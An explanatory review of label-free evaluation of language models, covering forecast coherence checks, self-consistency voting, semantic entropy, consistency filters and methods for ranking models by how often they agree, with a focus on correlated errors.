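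The conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, while negation had a fairly strong correlation on one set and a negative one on the other. One possible reason is that some checks are too easy to pass by hedging. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the two conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the "but" check, because 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5. Those three checks had the highest correlations on the news questions. On the other set, the conditional checks again had the highest correlations, though "but" reached only 0.20.

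The evidence is thin, however. Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters, many of them the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any that did worse than always predicting 50%, which leaves at most 14. Even if those 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.71 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and the interval for −0.36 would include zero.

General ability is a further complication, since a stronger model may be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a labelled multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks combined did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49, although a second measure, based on a statistical test instead of a trader's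 profit, reached 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check is the most likely to add information beyond general ability.

Comparing one model before and after training avoids some of these differences between models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of past events made it a better forecaster and reduced its total inconsistency by 15% on questions from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. But its violations of the negation rule rose by 46%. An evaluator who relied on that check alone would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

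### Testing every relation at once

Ten checks don't cover everything that probability theory requires. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests testing all the requirements together, using a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Under this theorem, a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if there is no "Dutch book", a combination of bets against the set that guarantees a profit. If there is no Dutch book against the whole set, no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction.

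*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this to 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Andrews and Sarkar showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. They then asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be built from those ranges. In one case, one model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the two together 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader who split a one-dollar stake equally among bets on these three events would be sure of a profit of about 1.1 cents.

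Andrews and Sarkar's score is the highest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, at fixed prices. The forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.05 by this measure and 0.01 by that of Paleka and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The average score over 100 cases ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

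This is stronger support than the 2024 results gave, and it comes from newer models and a complete test. It may not carry over to other subjects. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, so a good Brier score here probably comes mostly from knowing how often each range occurs, and these frequencies add up automatically. Forecasting elections and wars well takes more than knowing such frequencies. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

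Coherence also depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probabilities. They tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Adding an irrelevant note, such as one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased its incoherence by about tenfold in the worst cases. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. Random variation played little part, since 95% of the answers were identical across five runs.

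*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reaches a more favourable verdict, reporting that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. Differences in how the studies asked their questions may help explain this. A model that sees related questions together can make its probabilities consistent, but users usually ask one question at a time.

These tests are useful mainly because they work before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar scored forecasts of stock returns up to ten years ahead. However, coherent forecasts can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is perfectly coherent.

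### Does removing contradictions improve accuracy?

If inconsistency causes error, removing it should make forecasts better. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model a question and some related ones, then replaces the model's forecast with the price that the trader in their scheme would set. They applied it to GPT-4o mini, repeating the correction up to four times. (The result is still not perfectly consistent, because the correction for each question draws on a slightly different set of related questions.)

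Repairing negation cut the average negation violation on the news questions from 0.036 to 0.004. But the conditional violation more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score got worse, from 0.185 to 0.201. The forecasts for the opposite questions were presumably less accurate than the original ones, so mixing the two made the results worse.

Other repairs did better. The paraphrase version lowered the Brier score to 0.175, and the expected-evidence version lowered it to 0.173 and reduced violations on all the other checks. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. That is fair for the method as a whole, but the expected-evidence results look more promising, though they may simply show the benefit of averaging several forecasts.

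Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why correcting an inconsistency can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely, and the smallest correction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong.

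Yuan, Alur and colleagues then tested several repairs on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square), so even a fairly recent model with good sources can contradict itself badly. The smallest correction removed every violation they measured but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the score 4% worse.

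Their own method did best. They trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the probabilities together. This reduced violations by 82% to 90%, depending on the type, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The training used the outcomes of past events, so the method is not label-free. When the smaller model was given the forecasts without the reasoning, the improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7%, about the same as from the smallest correction. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on the evidence in the reasoning.

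## How often is a consistent answer wrong?

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and count how many of the answers agree. Many systems treat high agreement as a sign that the answer is right. How often a consistent answer is wrong depends on how often the model is wrong and how often it repeats the same wrong answer.

### Why agreement might signal correctness

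A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If a model's mistakes are unrelated, they should be spread over many answers, while its correct attempts all give the same one. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, and the other 60% split evenly among six wrong answers. The most common answer in 40 attempts will be right about 99% of the time. But if the 60% all give the same wrong answer, the most common answer will be right only about 10% of the time, and more attempts will lower that figure.

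*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency voting, a method based on the assumption that wrong answers usually differ from one another. The evaluator shows the model a few worked examples so that it reasons step by step, samples many solutions (40 in the paper), and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

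In one problem used by Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 miles when it generated a single solution without random sampling. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 miles, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the most common sampled answer raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% without any labels. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

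Voting works when answers are easy to match, such as numbers or option letters. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the idea to whole sentences. The evaluator samples about ten answers, and a language model groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The evaluator then computes the entropy over the groups, the same measure of spread as for paraphrases:

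SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, which can be its share of the answers. Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 have a semantic entropy of 0.80 in natural logarithms. The grouping can go wrong. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look uncertain.

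Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

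### Ranking answers and trusting them

The usual measure for such methods is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have agreement of 100%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers have 80% and 50%. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to look more certain than right ones.

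Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer. The models in that comparison, such as Llama 2, are several generations old.

AUROC does not show how often a consistent answer is wrong, because it does not depend on the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose 90% of a model's right answers are consistent and 30% of its wrong ones are. The AUROC of this yes-or-no signal is 0.80 whatever the model's accuracy, but the share of consistent answers that are wrong is 1.7% on a test where the model is 95% accurate and 25% on a test where it is 50% accurate.

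The LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, is now at the easy end of this range. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, asked eight models each of 1,037 LSAT questions five times. When a leading model's majority answer was wrong, the model had typically given that answer all five times, so more samples would not have helped. But such questions were rare. GPT-5 gave five identical answers to 92.8% of the questions, and its majority answer was right on 99.0%. Even if all the remaining errors were unanimous, only about 1% of its unanimous answers would be wrong.

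### Errors that repeat

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement to match accuracy in base models, which are trained only to predict text. The paper calls a model calibrated if, for example, the majority answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of the samples agree. If a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. However, the model can make this adjustment only if it can tell how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

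In more than 650 experiments on models from four families, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family, a version trained on preferences between answers was badly calibrated, while the base model and a version trained on example answers did better.

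Step-by-step reasoning also broke the match between consistency and accuracy on mathematics problems, because a model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models erred on the safe side, since their majority answers on GSM8K were almost always right but often won by a narrow margin. Most models in use today have had further training and reason before they answer, so the theory gives little reassurance about them.

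Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as consistent when a model's answer without random sampling and 15 randomly sampled answers were all wrong and had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

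Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods detect each kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.46 when all were consistent. The low score is partly due to how they selected the consistent errors. They chose answers whose samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors should be close to zero. If it were exactly zero for every wrong answer, a right answer could at best tie with a wrong one, and the AUROC could not exceed 0.5.

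The results for methods that were not used to select the errors are more informative. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on consistent ones. A small classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on consistent ones. Consistent errors therefore resemble right answers in other ways too, though not completely. Adding the internal activity of a second model that read the same answers raised the classifier's AUROC on consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

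Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, because their reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. In all ten comparisons (five benchmarks and two model sizes), two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that when a majority vote is wrong, the wrong samples often all give the same answer, and that they agree more in models built for reasoning.

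But reasoning also made errors rarer. In Althoubi's tests, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement still ranked answers well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning on and 0.87 to 0.96 with it off. These AUROCs are much higher than the 0.46 reported by Tan and colleagues because they cover the normal mix of errors instead of only the consistent ones. Althoubi also tried giving confident answers more weight in the vote, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than the plain vote.

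### High agreement on hard questions

Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

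The lowest correlation came from the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so high-agreement answers were only slightly less likely to be wrong. Low agreement was somewhat more informative, since the figures imply an error rate of about 65% in the remaining cases. GPT-4.1, which the paper calls a frontier model, dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 mini got 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong.

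Lucky guesses explain some of this weakness. On a four-option test, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and no measure of its confidence can separate those answers from the wrong guesses. Althoubi gives a formula for the best AUROC possible under these conditions. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of a lucky guess. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

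K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

For GPT-4.1, with a = 0.48 and c = 0.25, this gives about 0.82. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the agreement also came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although the sample was too small to measure the drops precisely.

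Ding also ran a small check on newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. High-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures need caution because Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the questions right, whereas in Althoubi's tests the small Qwen3-8B with reasoning on was right in at least half of its samples on 66% of GPQA Diamond. Either the 48 questions were unusually hard or the set-up was faulty. Errors in the answer key may also have contributed. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of their 46 shared questions wrong, and on one of these all four chose D where the key had B. The 48% figure therefore applies to an older model on very hard questions, and even then it may be too high.

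Agreement still helped save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. The rule used 60% fewer samples on average with the same error rate, because the remaining samples would rarely have changed the vote.

### What a consistency filter leaves behind

An evaluator can also use consistency as a filter, accepting consistent answers and sending the rest to a person. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many errors such a filter would miss. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, three-quarters of them from professional exams. They applied up to ten kinds of change to each question, only one of which resembled ordinary repetition, and made three versions of each. The other changes included reordering the options, translating the text and adding irrelevant details.

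Each observation in their data covers one question under one kind of change. It records whether the model's answer was right and how consistent its answers were, on an entropy-based scale from 0 to 1 like the one used for paraphrases. They counted scores of 0.8 or more as high consistency.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency (accepted) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
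| Low consistency (rejected) | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

The filter lowers the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But the accepted set still contains 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%). The filter rejects the other 801 errors, along with 1,577 correct answers.

The 60% is slightly better than it sounds, because the filter accepts 90% of all observations, and accepting the same number at random would have left 90% of the errors in the accepted set. As a yes-or-no signal, high consistency has an AUROC of 0.66 here, so it carries some information but not much. Consistent errors made up 48% of all errors on the easiest exam but 83% on questions that required a calculation from financial tables.

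Zhang and colleagues report that a stricter threshold hardly helps. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of observations that were both consistent and wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%, and almost all of that drop came before 0.6. They see this as evidence that the errors are a stable property of the models, but much of the pattern follows from how consistency is scored. Each multiple-choice question has four answers to compare, one for the original and one for each of its three versions. The score is 1 if all four match and 0.59 if one differs, and no score in between is possible. A threshold of 0.8 therefore already requires all four answers to match, and a stricter test would need more versions.

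The 23,170 observations also come from only 800 questions, about 29 per question, so a single misunderstood question can add many errors to the table. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. This seems right, since the error rate among accepted answers has ranged from about 1% for GPT-5 on the LSAT to 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

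### Do models share their consistent errors?

A second model could catch a consistent error if it didn't make the same one. The results of the three studies on this seem to conflict.

| Study | What it counted | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Share of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors that Llama 3.1 70B also made consistently | 9.6% | Not reported |
| Ding | Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, how often they chose the same option | 50–71% | 27–38% |
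| Zhang and colleagues | Items that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both got consistently wrong | 159 of 4,264 | 45 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that consistent errors are often specific to one model. Zhang and colleagues found 3.54 times as many shared errors as expected if the models failed independently, and conclude that comparing models does not detect these shared errors.

The two figures measure different things and could both be true of the same pair of models. Suppose each of two models makes consistent errors on 27 out of 1,000 questions. If the errors were independent, the models would share about 0.7 of them on average (27 × 27/1,000). If the models shared 9.6% of their errors, they would have about 2.6 in common, roughly 3.5 times as many. The errors would then be far from independent, but the second model would still avoid about 90% of the first model's consistent errors.

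The overlap itself was probably also larger in the financial tests. An expected 45 shared errors in 4,264 items implies that each model got roughly 10% wrong, or about 440 items, if their error rates were similar. They shared 282 errors of all kinds, nearly two-thirds of that number. (The expected 45 seems to include inconsistent errors too. If so, the like-for-like ratio is 282 to 45, or 6.3.)

Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Tan and colleagues used free-form questions and looked for the same mistake in both models, while most of the financial questions offered a few fixed options. The models in the financial tests were also much stronger, and a question that two strong models both get wrong is more likely to be very hard or to have a faulty answer key.

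Two models can exceed the chance figure of Zhang and colleagues without sharing a misconception, because a hard question makes both more likely to fail. Ding's comparison avoids this problem by including only questions that both models got wrong, but it uses only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and the result for Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Each of these results covers only a few models, and larger studies give a better idea of how common shared errors are.

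## Can agreement between models show which are more accurate?

If models made their mistakes independently, their answers alone would be enough to work out each one's accuracy. Two accurate models agree often because they are usually both right. Most methods for ranking models without labels rely on this fact, and all of them can produce wrong rankings when models make the same mistakes.

### From agreement to accuracy

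Suppose two models answer questions with two options and are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of agreement is

A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each factor on the right measures how far a model is from guessing, on a scale from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (a perfect model). Two models give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to solve for them. A third model adds one unknown and two equations, making three of each.

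Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve model 1 and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for model 2 and 0.7 for model 3.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Those three models would agree exactly as often as the three good ones, so the evaluator has to assume that the models beat chance. With three or more options, this ambiguity disappears in theory, because knowing that an answer is wrong no longer shows which one is right. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that agreement among pairs and trios of models then determines their accuracies, even if every model does worse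 than chance. The proof still assumes that the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

Now suppose models 1 and 2 tend to be wrong on the same questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of questions. If both are wrong on 5% instead, their agreement rises from 0.74 to 0.80, while their agreement with model 3 can stay the same. The calculation then overestimates the accuracy of models 1 and 2 and underestimates that of model 3, giving about 0.95, 0.84 and 0.68.

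The calculation ranks the three models correctly in this example, but it doesn't always. Suppose two models are each 70% accurate and a third is 80% accurate. If the errors were independent, the two weaker models would both be wrong on 9% of questions. If they are both wrong on more than 11%, they agree with each other more often than with the better model, and the calculation ranks the better model last. At 15%, the estimated accuracies are 82%, 82% and 69%.

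With three models, the evaluator can't detect shared errors, because three accuracies can fit the three pairwise agreement rates exactly. Four models give six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so a poor fit can reveal that some models share errors. But if all the models make the same mistake, the equations may fit perfectly, with the mistake counted as the right answer.

### Estimating accuracies and answers together

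In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the accuracy of each respondent at the same time. It starts with a guess at each respondent's reliability and then alternates two steps. The first uses the reliabilities to compute how likely each answer is to be right. The second sets each respondent's reliability to the average probability that its answers are right. The steps repeat until the figures stop changing. (Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation maximisation, or EM.)

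Suppose the method starts with a reliability of 0.6 for each of three models, and on one question with two options, model 1 answers A while the other two answer B. The probability of B is then 60%. Over many questions, model 1 agrees with the others more often than they agree with each other, so its reliability rises. If the reliabilities reach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, model 1's vote for A is almost as strong as the other two votes together, and the probability of B falls to 51%.

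In October 2026 Rozza and colleagues tested a simplified version on nine language models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 1,560 mostly multiple-choice questions. They sampled eight answers per question from each model and used the full spread of those answers, not just the most common one. The combined answers were 76.9% accurate, compared with 63.0% for a simple majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model. Accuracy was 76.2% when they set the reliabilities from labelled questions instead, but the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for variation in the fitting. Most of the gain over the best model came from 120 school mathematics problems, on which that model was fairly weak.

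Weights based on agreement were therefore about as useful as weights based on labels, at least for combining these models' answers. Ranking the models is a slightly different task. The best evidence on it comes from two rival estimators by Ai and colleagues, which Rozza and colleagues ran on the 1,440 multiple-choice questions. Both ranked the nine models almost perfectly, and the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.97. But both overstated every model's accuracy, by an average of 0.14 for one and 0.10 for the other. Errors shared between models would push the estimates up in this way. The ranking was also fairly easy to get right, because the models' overall accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%.

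The EM procedure can also settle on a badly wrong solution. When Rozza and colleagues gave it one answer per model and a starting reliability of 0.3, it assigned very low reliabilities to the strongest models, and only about 9% of its combined answers were correct. This solution fitted the models' answers better than the sensible one it reached from a starting reliability of 0.6. A good fit therefore does not prove that the estimates are right, and the method relies partly on the assumption that models are mostly reliable.

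Small groups of models were especially prone to failure. One variant, which counted each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence, failed on 58 of the 84 possible groups of three. Rozza and colleagues suggest checking how often the combined answer matches the most common one. On one split of the data, this check detected 54 of the 58 failures with two false alarms, but it assumes that the most common answer is usually right.

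Even the version that worked gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, when only 76.9% were right. Treating related answers as independent evidence would tend to produce this kind of overconfidence.

### Ranking without estimating accuracy

Evaluators can rank models by accuracy without estimating the accuracies themselves. In the formula for two-option questions, if a fixed reference model beats chance, the other models' agreement with it rises with their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for their mutual consistency method. The proof assumes that there are infinitely many questions, that the reference beats guessing, and that its errors are independent of those of the models being tested.

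A single reference model works badly. On the MATH competition problems, agreement with a randomly chosen reference correlated with true accuracy at only 0.28 on average. Weak references barely separated good models from bad ones, and references tended to give higher scores to models from their own series, such as Llama 2. Yuan and colleagues therefore use every model as a reference and give more weight to those that score well. They then drop the lowest-scoring reference, recompute the scores, and repeat this for as long as the average score rises.

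They also recommend questions of moderate difficulty, because their method did better on the parts of MATH where the models were more accurate. This limits the method, which is meant to evaluate models on questions that nobody can label.

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) compares three models at a time. Each model rates the other two, for example by checking whose answers are closer to its own, and the model that both others rate as worse drops out. A fast version brings in the next model and repeats the process until the top two remain, then ranks the rest in the same way. A slower version compares every possible trio and gives more weight to ratings from models that win often.

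Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the three accuracies, from highest to lowest, and let m be the largest share of questions on which any two models give the same wrong answer. The right model is sure to drop out if

a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1 − m

If two models have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and m = 0.05, the third model's accuracy must be below 0.65. The method can work when this condition fails, but it can also go wrong. In the earlier example, the two 70% models would vote out the 80% model if they were wrong together on more than 11% of questions.

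Dhurandhar and colleagues found that their method did very poorly in simulated tests with few answer options, which they attribute to the small number of possible wrong answers. A simpler explanation may be that the simulated models were too inaccurate. In the simulation they plot, the best of the 25 models is right half the time. On yes-or-no questions, that is no better than guessing, so the others would do worse than chance and agreement would favour the less accurate ones.

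In *ReasonerRank*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first score the models' explanations. Each model must provide an answer, three reasoning steps, supporting evidence and a conclusion. It loses a point for each missing part, and scores higher when each reasoning step is close in meaning to the next and to some of the evidence. The highest-scoring models then vote on each question, and the final ranking depends on how often each model agrees with the vote.

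The method assumes models that follow the format and explain themselves coherently are also more often right. The results of Zhang, Yuan and colleagues are evidence against this. Their study compares rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings. Before the vote, the ranking of 14 models on the MMLU exam had an overlap of 0.47 with the true one, below the average of about 0.54 that a random order would get by their formula. After the vote the overlap was 0.83, so nearly all the useful information came from agreement. The overlap also depended on the number of voters. With 16 models, it ranged from 0.71 with four voters to 0.82 with seven, and an evaluator without labels cannot tell which number of voters is best.

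Open-ended tasks need another approach, because two good essays rarely match. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), uses several model judges, which choose the better of two outputs. Each model i has a quality score sᵢ, and each judge k has a discrimination γₖ that shows how sharply it responds to differences in quality:

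P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If two models' scores are one point apart, a judge with γ = 3.5 picks the better model 97% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.05 picks it 51% of the time. These were roughly the highest and lowest values of γ in one experiment. The method finds the scores and discriminations that best explain all the choices, so judges that choose almost at random have little influence.

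Xu and colleagues point out that a judge's discrimination is relative to the ranking the method inferred and does not measure objective correctness. They also assume that the judges' errors are independent once quality is taken into account. If every judge preferred longer answers, the method would treat length as quality.

The table shows how well each ranking matched a ranking based on labels or human votes, and how well a simpler method did on the same data.

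| Study | Test | Full method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 16 models, competition mathematics | Correlation 0.97 | 0.87, averaging agreement with all models |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | 40 models, news summaries | Overlap 0.89 | 0.81, matching the most common answer |
| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues | 14 models, MMLU | Overlap 0.83 | 0.80, matching the most common answer |
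| Xu and colleagues | 20 chatbots, compared with human votes | Rank correlation 0.996 | 0.970, giving all judges equal weight |

The rows use different measures, so comparing them does not show which method is best. Within each row, the simpler method achieves most of the more complex method's performance. The comparison for news summaries is the least convincing, because its "true" ranking came from counting word pairs shared with a reference summary.

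Some of the improvements are smaller than they look. Xu and colleagues report that weighting the judges moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched the general view of the 2023 chatbots they tested. But GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003 points, and each score had a 95% confidence interval about 0.4 points wide.

Agreement can also rank models by how often they invent things. *CrossCheckGPT* measures how consistent the information in one system's output is with the outputs of others, on the assumption that different systems make up different things. Its scores correlated with human judgements at 98% and 89% on two benchmarks.

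### Informative answers and popular ones

A model can score well on agreement by giving a common answer, even when that answer carries no information. Suppose the right answer is "no" on 80% of questions, and a good model is right 90% of the time whichever answer is correct. A model that always says "no" agrees with the good model on 74% of questions. A model that is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct also agrees with the good model on 74%, although its answers, unlike the constant "no", depend on the question.

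Peer prediction methods encourage people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers, by rewarding answers that help predict what others say. In a version that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013, the score is how often two respondents agree on the same question, minus how often one's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. The model that always says "no" matches the good model 74% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, so it scores zero. The other model matches it 74% of the time on the same question but only 59% of the time on different ones, so it scores 0.15.

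Both models are 80% accurate on this test, so the score measures information rather than accuracy. It also does not correct for shared misconceptions, because two models that make the same mistakes predict each other very well.

A related method can sometimes find a right answer that most respondents miss. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know better say "no" and expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more common than the average prediction, so the method chooses it even if most people say "yes".

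Ai and colleagues adapted this idea to language models, replacing stated predictions with statistics on how the models' answers correlate. On Rozza and colleagues' 1,560 questions, the adapted method was 69.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote. Rozza and colleagues' own method reached 72.3% using the same single answers. On questions where at least one model had the right answer but it was not the clear favourite, the majority vote was right 6% of the time, the adapted method 27% and Rozza and colleagues' method 45%.

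### Are errors independent?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

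*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, allows for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway. In simplified form, their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would have. (The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.) In the earlier example, shared errors raised the agreement between models 1 and 2 from 0.74 to 0.80, so κ is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

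The strongest models are often close in accuracy, so a small excess of shared errors can make a label-free ranking put them in the wrong order. An evaluator also can't use κ to check for this without labels, because the expected agreement depends on the models' true accuracies.

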